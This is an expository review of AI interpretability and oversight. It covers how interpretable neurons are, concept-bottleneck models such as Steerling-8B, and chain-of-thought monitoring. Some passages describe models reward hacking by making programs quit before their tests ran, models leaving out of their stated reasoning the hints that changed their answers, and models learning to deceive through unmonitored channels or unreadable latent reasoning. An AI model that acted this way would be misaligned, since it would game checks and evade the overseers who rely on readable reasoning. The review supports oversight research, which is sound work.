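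In many current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs, which Cammarata calls poles, can have different functions. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and only 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Earlier estimates were much lower. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found clear explanations for 35% of neurons in ordinary models, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These figures depend too much on the tools and definitions used to show how much the models themselves have improved.

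Cammarata acknowledges that the share of single-purpose neurons depends on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it and on what they count as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata explains most such mixtures by recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually extends its role to neighbouring ideas. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses might think they were unrelated.

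*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested the claim on a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts on each run, and the loss rose by 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom comes close to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

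At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write instead of only at what makes them fire. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation a:

change in h = a × w

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" on both a question about password-cracking software and one about the New Testament, because the answers are John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The neuron looks clearly polysemantic if judged only by the topics it fires on, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

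This finding is narrower than Cammarata's. A neuron that contributes one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another would pass the test, because it never contributes both at once. That may be enough for an auditor studying a particular output, but someone who wants to know everything a neuron might do needs Cammarata's stronger claim.

### What redesign could still fix

If these results hold, designs like the softmax linear unit addressed a smaller problem than their inventors supposed. But one of Cammarata's experiments supports the idea behind them, argued by Elhage and colleagues, that architecture can greatly affect how readable a model is. InceptionV1, an older image model, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training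 data the same. Between 99 and 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Changes that help a model learn can therefore also make it more readable, so developers who compare architectures for performance could measure readability at the same time.

The number of neurons is a harder problem. inneratom-ai counted how many neurons 23 open models each had to keep per token at Goodfire's standard of a 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary dense models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6. In Goodfire's own test model, about 18% of active neurons remained once the count included an always-on expert that the original figure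 had left out.

An auditor would rarely have to read all of these, because the test requires a model to stay good at predicting everything, while a single behaviour can depend on far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. But someone still has to find the right neurons, and a more complicated behaviour, such as planning a deception, may involve many more. Designs that reduce the number of active parts could help even if every part is already readable.

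Small percentages also leave a lot unexplained in a large model. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, or 3.3 million poles. If 2 to 4% of the poles are not understood, roughly 65,000 to 130,000 remain unexplained, and any of them might matter in a rare situation. The texts used to make the estimates matter too, because auditors are often looking for behaviour that ordinary text does not bring out. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish and prompts that teach the model a new pattern as it reads.

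Making neurons readable does not confine a capability to one place, either. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, even though most of them represented related concepts. A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who needs to delete a capability therefore still has a reason to use gradient routing, even if the neurons are readable.

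The same study suggests that auditors can already do useful work on unmodified models. Shone and Dunlap could help an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a retrained model by comparing each of its neurons with the counterpart in the original. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This evidence all concerns MLP neurons and shows much less about how attention selects the information they receive, so sparse attention may have more problems left to solve than designs that reshape the neurons.

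## Routing predictions through named concepts

The designer of a concept bottleneck chooses named concepts first and then trains the model to make its predictions through them, whereas researchers who study a finished network look for readable parts and name them afterward. Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, applies this idea to more than 33,000 concepts and can show how much each one added to the score of every token it writes. But an unknown share of each score comes from unnamed parts, and the named concepts mostly describe the topic of a text, which is often not what an auditor is looking for.

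### Correcting a concept

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020, for systems that sort inputs into categories. It works in two steps:

x → c → y

A neural network turns the input x into a list of scores c, one for each named concept. A second function, often just a weighted sum, predicts the answer y from those scores alone. Take a made-up loan model with two concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, that approves an application if this total is positive:

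4 × (stable income) − 5 × (heavy debt)

An applicant with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 3.6 − 4.0 = −0.4, so the model refuses the loan. A loan officer who checks the file may notice that the debt score includes a mortgage the applicant has already paid off. Changing that score from 0.8 to 0.1 raises the total to 3.1, and the model then approves the loan. With an ordinary network, the officer could overrule the decision but could not see which mistake led to it.

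Training requires examples with labels for the concepts as well as the answers, and it minimises

prediction loss + λ × concept loss

The prediction loss compares y with the correct answer, the concept loss compares c with the concept labels, and λ sets the balance between them. Developers can train both steps together on this combined loss, or train them separately so that the second step learns from the correct concept labels instead of the network's own scores.

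A strict bottleneck discards anything the list of concepts leaves out. If job history helps predict who repays a loan but no concept covers it, the model cannot use it. In their survey of intrinsic designs, Gao and colleagues identify this as a common reason strict bottlenecks are less accurate than ordinary networks.

### Leakage and side channels

When developers train both steps together, the network can lower its prediction loss by using the concept scores to pass along information that the concepts leave out, which is called leakage. Suppose the correct label for applicants with heavy debt is 1. The network could give younger applicants with heavy debt a score of 0.95 and older ones 0.85. Both scores mean "yes" and keep the concept loss small, but the second step can now use age in its prediction. The officer sees a correct statement about debt and no sign that the score also encodes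 the applicant's age.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026), the Guide Labs paper on Steerling-8B, gives the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. Editing the concept does not expose this problem. An auditor could predict exactly how changing the concept's value would alter the output and still have an incomplete idea of what the value meant.

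Training the two steps separately stops the prediction loss from encouraging leakage, because that loss no longer affects the concept scores. But the second step is then not trained on the imperfect scores it will receive in use.

Another response is to add a side channel for information that the named concepts miss. CB-LLM, a version for language models, trains the side channel adversarially to remove information about the named concepts, so that it cannot duplicate them. This training does not limit how much the answer depends on the side channel.

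Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. The vector can capture more detail about the concept, but it also has more room for unlabelled information. Codebook features use no labels. They make the model build its activations from a limited set of learned vectors, and researchers then have to work out what each vector means.

### Where the 33,000 concepts came from

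A loan model can manage with a handful of concepts. A general language model needs a very long list, and training text with labels for every item on it. Madsen and colleagues automated the work with a pipeline called Atlas, which has three stages:

1. **Tagging.** They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, mostly of about 150 tokens. An existing language model, Mistral Small 3.1, tagged each chunk with its topics, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
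2. **Grouping.** An algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, putting "missing dog" with "missing pet", for example. Mistral rated how coherent each cluster was, and the researchers dropped about 17,000. Mistral named the rest, and the researchers merged near-duplicates.
3. **Labelling.** They trained a smaller model to recognise the resulting concepts and used it to label 1.5 trillion tokens of training text.

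The final list has 33,732 concepts. Science accounts for 38% of them, technology and the social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%.

A language model can give a convincing name to a cluster that means nothing, so Madsen and colleagues also ran a study with people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest lift:

lift = (how often the word appears in text with the concept) / (how often it appears in all text)

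A word that makes up 1 in 1,000 words overall but 1 in 50 in text about the concept has a lift of 20. Nine participants saw only these lists and judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent one in 17%. They also wrote their own names for the concepts. Eight participants then rated several possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

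| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A different concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 |

The Atlas names are therefore at least as good as names people wrote from the same evidence. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not validate every concept. They tested the names against the training text, so the study also cannot show that the trained model uses a concept in the sense its name suggests.

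### Splitting one token's score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Instead of writing strictly from left to right, it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over many steps. Its 32 transformer layers produce a vector h of 4,096 numbers for each position. In an ordinary model, the final step converts h directly into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first divides it into three parts:

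h = k + u + ε

Here k is the part from named concepts, and u is the part from 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model forms during training without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Each concept has a fixed vector, and at each position a small network gives it an activation between 0 and 1. To get k, the model multiplies each named concept's vector by its activation and adds up the results. It computes u the same way from the unnamed concepts. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can be active at one position.

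The score for a token y is the dot product of h with that token's output weights, W_y. Dot products add up, so the score divides in the same way:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

The next table is an example with invented numbers. It shows the score the model gives "reef" as the last word of "The divers photographed the coral ___".

| Part | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
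|---|---|---|---|
| Marine biology (named) | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Tourism (named) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Unnamed concept A | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Unnamed concept B | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Residual | | | 0.6 |
| **Score for "reef"** | | | **6.0** |

The named concepts contribute 4.0, or two thirds of the score. Suppose the only other candidate is "wall", with a score of 4.0 that does not depend on marine biology. The probability of "reef" is then 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If a user switches off only marine biology, the score for "reef" falls to 2.4 and its probability to 17%. The user can calculate this from the table without running the model again.

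### Training the model to use its concepts

Madsen and colleagues add three losses to the usual prediction loss. The concept loss compares the named concepts' activations with the Atlas labels. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to account for whatever the named ones leave out. The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts. During training, the researchers also randomly delete the residual, at first 10% of the time and later 30%, so that the model does not learn to depend on it.

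The Atlas labels say which concepts a chunk contains but not where. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that a concept appears at least once in the chunk:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_T)

where k₁ to k_T are the concept's activations at the positions the model has to fill in. One strong activation is enough to satisfy this, but so are many weak ones. With 150 positions at 0.02 each, the formula gives 95%, although no single position points to the concept. Madsen and colleagues later added a small dataset with labels for individual tokens, which should help the model place concepts more precisely.

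To limit leakage, they first gave the final step the correct concept labels, then gradually switched to the model's own activations. They tested the timing of this switch on a smaller model, scoring from 1 to 5 how well the tokens each concept promotes match its name. The score reached about 3.7 when they kept using the correct labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased the labels out completely during pretraining. Both versions predicted text equally well, so a developer who tracked only capability would not have noticed the difference.

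### What the scaling experiments show

Madsen and colleagues then asked whether the penalty for using concepts grows with model size. They trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without concepts. For each of these four families, they chose four compute budgets and trained four to six sizes of model at each. They describe the range as three orders of magnitude, but the budgets they list for these models run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, which extends the range much further, but only for diffusion models with concepts.

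They conclude that concepts impose a small, fixed offset instead of a growing penalty. However, they express the offset as a change in the exponents of fitted curves, not as a gap in loss. The curves have the form

L = aC^α

where L is the best loss at compute C, and a and α are constants. The last column of the table converts each exponent into the fall in loss from ten times as much compute.

| Family | α | Fall in loss from 10 times the compute |
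|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 12.9% |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11.5% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% |

Madsen and colleagues offer a modest explanation for why these curves show models with concepts improving faster than ordinary ones, apparently on course to overtake them. Every model has the same list of concepts, so the concept module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. The module holds back the smallest models most, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. The experiments are evidence against a penalty that grows quickly, but this distortion makes it hard to tell how large the remaining penalty is.

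Researchers also used the small models to predict the loss of the larger Steerling-8B. A curve that levels off at high compute predicted 2.61, and a simple power law predicted about 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the closer prediction.

#### Comparison with other 8B models

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. Steerling-8B was about 10% below that mean in relative terms, but it outscored two of the models, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B.

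The gap was larger after Madsen and colleagues trained the model to follow instructions. That version averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, some of them harder, which is about a quarter lower than the 45.4% mean of five comparable models.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the concepts, because the other models also had different training data, methods and amounts of compute. Steerling-8B's pretraining also had problems unrelated to interpretability, including too little mathematics and code. A fairer test would compare it with an ordinary 8B diffusion model trained with the same data and compute, but Madsen and colleagues did not train one.

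#### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues make the more surprising claim that larger models become easier to understand. All four measures they tracked improved with compute in both model families that had concepts.

| Measure | What it checks | Steerling-8B | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether activations match the Atlas labels | 0.002 | 0.002 |
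| Independence loss (lower is better) | Whether the named and unnamed parts overlap | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | How much of the score comes from concepts of either kind | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment (1 to 5, higher is better) | Whether the tokens a concept promotes match its name | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept loss of about 0.002 is weak evidence that the model predicts concepts well. In a test of the labelling model, a typical chunk received about eight of the 33,732 labels. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have about the same loss. The improvement in loss with scale is more informative than its absolute value.

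The alignment score has a different weakness. Mistral both named the concepts and judged the alignment, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the name and the rating. The average concept in Steerling-8B scored a little below 4, on a scale where 3 means that many of the tokens are off-topic and 4 means that most of them fit.

Instruction training nearly doubled the independence loss, which means the named and unnamed parts overlapped more. Madsen and colleagues suggest that the shift between a user's text and the model's answer makes concepts harder to predict. Whatever the cause, an auditor could not assume that measurements on the base model still applied to the version people use.

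### What bypasses the named concepts

The split of each score is exact because Madsen and colleagues define the residual, ε, as what remains of h after subtracting k and u, so the three parts always add up to h. The split would be just as exact with 33,000 random vectors in place of the named concepts, so exactness is not evidence that the concepts matter. Madsen and colleagues warn that a dominant residual would leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

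Steerling-8B does not have a strict bottleneck, because everything in h still reaches the final step. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) diagrams the architecture and likewise classes it as a residual model. Training, rather than the architecture, pushes predictions through the concepts, so how well that worked has to be measured.

Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over chance. They kept the residual because they could not tell how the drop in accuracy would change in larger models.

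The measure called concept contribution shows how much the finished model relies on the residual. For each token it calculates

(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

and the average for Steerling-8B is 0.876. About 12% of the total therefore bypasses both kinds of concept. But the figure combines named and unnamed concepts, and Madsen and colleagues do not report them separately. In the invented example, this measure would be 90% even though named concepts supplied only 67% of the score.

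The absolute values can also mislead. If the named part adds 5, the unnamed part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 2, the final score is 2. The two kinds of concept cancel out and the residual accounts for the entire score, yet the concepts' measured share is 10/12, or 83%. An auditor would need the three signed contributions for each token, which Steerling-8B can provide.

About 135,000 concept vectors cannot all be at right angles in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many must overlap, although Madsen and colleagues also write that the design sidesteps superposition because every concept has its own vector. To save memory, the researchers confined all the unnamed vectors to 256 dimensions. Steerling-8B still has an advantage over an ordinary model, because an auditor can read which concepts are active instead of having to infer them. But the same h could be divided among overlapping concepts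 in many ways, and the auditor sees only the division that training produced.

### The layers before the concepts

The concepts appear after all 32 layers, so the table for "reef" shows that marine biology raised the score, but not how the model arrived at marine biology. If earlier layers had compared two plans and discarded one, the concepts might describe only the topic of the resulting sentence. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit. They promise answers to particular questions about an output, and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

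Steerling-8B offers two other ways to examine an output. One estimates how much each word of the prompt affected the output, by gradually replacing the word's vector with the vector for a blank. This comparison is more meaningful than in most models because diffusion training has taught Steerling-8B to treat a blank as missing information. The estimate does not show the steps that connected the words to the answer.

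The other view finds passages in the training data that resemble an output. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), an essay by Guide Labs' chief executive that the company updated in March 2026, describes this as tracing which documents "drove" the output. The technical paper, which Adebayo co-wrote, more carefully describes the search as measuring similarity, not causation, so a passage it finds may have had no influence on the output.

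### Topics and intentions

An auditor who suspects a model of deceiving its users wants to know why it gave an answer, but most of the Atlas concepts describe what a text is about, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. A concept such as "tax law" could be equally active in an honest answer and a deliberately false one, and "network security" could be active in advice on defending a computer or on attacking it. The list includes about 80 labels for tone, but only eight that Madsen and colleagues class as relevant to alignment. They call these choices first attempts.

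The 101,196 unnamed concepts may include some that an auditor needs. Adebayo reports that they include one each for British spelling, corrupted characters and the word "you" in six languages. But people had to find and name these concepts after training, so this is still post-hoc interpretation, although the concepts are part of the model's own computation.

### Does editing a concept fix the answer?

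The loan officer in the first example could correct the model by changing one number. The evidence that such corrections work in Steerling-8B is mixed. Adebayo reports that suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful content cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a bigger improvement than training on 10,000 labelled examples produced.

Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model to write about each of 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding that concept's vector to the model's activations. After pretraining, about a third of the less common concepts did not respond at any strength, because pretraining had not included such edits. Further training that included them improved steering, which then scored 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how clearly the concept appears with how well the text reads. This was about as effective as describing the concept in the prompt, which had scored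 1.16 before the extra training.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) independently tested Steerling-8B on 400 descriptions of patients. Of these, 144 involved an urgent danger, and the model recognised the danger in 51. For each case, they then changed the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with that type of danger. The table covers the 132 dangerous cases that a doctor had written for the study, of which the model had originally missed 85 and recognised 47.

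| Edit | Missed dangers corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off 20 danger-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Set them to high values seen in successful cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Switch off 20 random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Editing the relevant concepts was no better than editing random ones. Oddly, switching danger-related concepts off revealed dangers better than any of the other four fixed levels the researchers tried. The most likely explanation is that almost any edit disturbed the model's answers, and some happened to improve.

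A post-hoc method did less damage. Basu and colleagues added a single direction to the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model. This corrected 19 of 79 missed dangers, leaving about three quarters uncorrected, and lost only 4 of 65 correct warnings.

This test does not settle how useful Steerling-8B's concepts are. Basu and colleagues describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, but only about 8% are, so the list may lack the distinctions that triage requires. They also set activations directly at the concept layer, while Guide Labs steers the model by adding vectors in earlier layers. Still, the original bottleneck models were supposed to let people override concept scores. The results suggest that an auditor could see which concepts contributed to a mistake and still be unable to correct it by changing their scores.

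### Larger models

If the list of concepts stayed the same, the concept module would make up less than 1% of the parameters in a model the size of today's most capable ones. Madsen and colleagues say this and their scaling results suggest that an interpretable frontier model is feasible. But a more capable model would probably need a longer list, and they hope to reach millions of concepts. Their predictions for interpretability are also less certain than those for loss. One fit to the small models predicted an independence loss of 2.16 for Steerling-8B and another predicted 0.62, but the actual value was 1.55.

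Steerling-8B's training also ended with imitating good answers. Leading models then go through long reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever gets results, and nobody has shown that named concepts keep their meanings during this training. The prediction loss already favored leaking information through Steerling-8B's concepts, and a reward for solving hard tasks could favor it more strongly.

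Madsen and colleagues propose making the concepts part of the reward, so that developers can train a model on which concepts it uses as well as on what it writes. This could discourage unwanted reasoning. But a model penalised when its "deception" concept is active could instead learn to deceive through the unnamed concepts or the residual, a risk that applies to any detector used in training.

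## Keeping a model's reasoning in readable text

Many leading models already write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This chain of thought can reveal a plan, which Steerling-8B's named concepts rarely do. An overseer, usually another AI model, can read it for warning signs. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability broadly as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

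In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI tested how much reading a model's reasoning helps to detect reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task. A model in training had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making a program quit before its tests could run. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught about 95% of the main cheats when it could read the reasoning and about 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

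Developers adopted written reasoning because it improves answers, and its usefulness to overseers was a side effect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from many of the leading laboratories, calls the ability to monitor this reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. Whether it lasts depends on how developers build their models and what they reward in training.

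### Why long reasoning has to be written down

A transformer does a fixed amount of sequential work for each token. In a model with 100 layers, information passes through at most 100 layers before the model chooses the next token. Attention can bring in information from earlier positions, but only from lower layers, so it can never carry a result from layer 100 back to layer 1. Only the chosen token can do that. Once the model has written it, the token enters at the bottom of the stack and the next pass can build on it. With L layers and n tokens of written working, the longest possible chain of dependent steps is therefore

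L × (n + 1)

That is 100 layers with no working, and 50,100 with 500 tokens of it.

Suppose a model has to start with the number 7, square it, add one, keep the last six digits, and repeat this 1,000 times. Each round depends on the previous result. If each round takes at least one layer, a 100-layer model cannot finish in a single pass, but it can finish over many passes if it writes down each result. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares this to jotting down working during a hard maths problem.

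Written reasoning helps a model build on earlier results only if the words carry information. If the model can write only a row of dots, it gains extra positions for parallel computation, but the dots do not carry any results back to the first layer.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory. The text is then part of the computation that produces the answer, so changing a step can change the answer. An auditor also does not need to know which neurons to examine, because any reasoning too long for one forward pass has to go through the text.

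The argument has two gaps. It shows that some of the reasoning must pass through the text, but not that a person will be able to read it, since a model could use private shorthand. It also doesn't cover harmful decisions that take little thought. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated the second problem in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Following a hint takes almost no computation, so neither model had to write about it.

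Models often write down things they could have worked out silently. This helps overseers, but nothing in the architecture enforces the behavior, and training can remove it.

### Reasoning in vectors

Text can carry much less information per step than a model's internal vectors. If a model chooses among 200,000 possible tokens, each choice conveys at most log₂(200,000), or about 17.6 bits. The vector used to make that choice might hold 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Much of that capacity is redundant, but the difference explains why researchers have tried to pass the vector itself back to the first layer. This is one form of latent reasoning, in which a model carries out its intermediate steps in vectors instead of words.

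In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta built a system of this kind, called Coconut, by training GPT-2 to use its final vector as its next input for several steps before returning to text. A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model doesn't have to commit to one as it does when it writes a token. On a logic test that required searching through many possible paths, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning, and used less than a third as many steps. On grade-school maths problems, Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning.

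Another approach, called looping or recurrent depth, is to run the same layers several times before choosing a token. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this type, with two layers at the start, four in a loop and two at the end. With 32 loops, information passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers, but the computer has to store only eight. A user can also run more loops on harder problems without needing a larger model.

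Looping threatens oversight more as the number of loops grows. If a 100-layer model runs its middle 50 layers twice, its depth rises to 150 layers. Like an ordinary 150-layer model, it still has to write down long reasoning. If it runs those layers 200 times, its depth is 10,050 layers, and it can carry out internally a chain of steps that would have taken the original model about 100 written tokens.

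This became a practical concern in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth. The use was reportedly limited. But according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could now increase it massively. Shlegeris did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worried most about later models that might reason almost entirely in vectors. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that laws might be needed to prevent a race to the bottom.

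Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that preserving chain-of-thought monitoring was a core goal of the company's research. He had co-written the 2025 position paper, and *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has also warned against a race toward AI whose reasoning can't be monitored. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) questions whether looping has much to do with hidden reasoning. The depth calculation supports this doubt for a small, fixed number of loops. Shlegeris and Greenblatt are mainly concerned about what happens if the number of loops grows.

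### Memory in vectors

An AI agent on a long task often keeps notes in a text file, and several agents working together usually send each other written messages. For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, including changes to memory. Future systems might store memories as vectors instead of text, or keep updating their weights between sessions.

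Vector memory would let a system save what it has worked out without putting it into words. This could be worse for auditors than a loop, because the memory could carry an unread plan from one session to the next. A loop ends when the model chooses a token, so whatever happened inside it has to be repeated or written down before the model can reason much further. An investigator can read a text file to learn what the agent knew before an incident, but would need a probe or a similar tool to interpret a vector, and would face the same doubts about faithfulness as with any other activations. Weights that kept changing would also put earlier audits out of date, as any update can.

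### Whether latent reasoning will take over

The experts in *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether opaque reasoning will replace readable text. Those who expect it to can point to the savings in tokens and memory, and to the extra information a vector holds. Greenblatt adds that opaque reasoning could easily scale faster than written reasoning.

Latent reasoning, in which a model passes vectors rather than text from one step to the next, is harder to train than written reasoning. During pretraining, an ordinary transformer processes every token in a passage at the same time, because it already has the whole text. If each step needs the vector from the step before, the steps have to run one at a time. The internet also contains a vast amount of written human reasoning for a model to imitate and none in the form of vectors. In long problems, choosing a token at each step rounds the model's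 state to one of a fixed set of options, so small numerical errors cannot build up as they can in a chain of vectors. Developers also read the chain of thought to find out why a model failed or whether it cheated in training.

These obstacles mostly concern open-ended reasoning in vectors. A few loops are much easier to train, so reasoning may be more likely to become unreadable gradually, as models do more computation between tokens. The reports about Astra fit that pattern better than a sudden switch away from text.

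### What models can work out without writing

Ordinary progress can also reduce how much a model has to write. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. The researchers measured monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model reasons when it cannot write anything before its answer and how well it can shape its written reasoning on request (controllability).

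Better pretraining improved unwritten reasoning. Wang and colleagues measured pretraining by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

In pretraining, a model has to predict text as other people wrote it and cannot add working of its own. When a document reads "17 tickets at £23 each cost £391", the model has to produce 391 in a single pass. Each fall in loss therefore partly reflects more reasoning that the model does without writing it down. Because pretraining aims to lower loss, this happens even if no developer chooses opaque reasoning.

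draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the pattern holds more widely: the lower a base model's perplexity, the more its finished version can do without writing. The correlation is strong, though newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides perplexity. draganover wants every leading laboratory to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. The proposed measure is a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time.

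Wang and colleagues found that some changes to architecture also improve reasoning that a model doesn't write out. We would expect this from the depth calculation for any design that adds sequential steps before each token, and draganover suggests that looping may add to the gains from pretraining.

AISI sees the same trend from outside the companies. In its pre-release tests, it measures how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without written working. Mathematics suits this test because problems are graded by difficulty and a model can rarely guess the answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models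 monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

A deception that depends on how people will react, or on what a computer system returns, may take many more steps to plan than a maths problem takes to solve, so a model that can solve the problem without writing out its reasoning may not be able to plan the deception that way. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it therefore gives an auditor good evidence against plans that need more reasoning than the model can do without writing it down, but only weak evidence against simpler ones. As models get better at unwritten reasoning, more plans will be simple enough for them to make without leaving evidence in the text.

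### Control over what the text shows

A model that has to write down its reasoning might still disguise it. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced CoT-Control, a test of this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words the problem would normally call for. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

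Scores for 13 models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models usually understood the instruction, but often kept breaking it even after noting in their reasoning that they were doing so. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher, while models that reasoned for longer scored lower.

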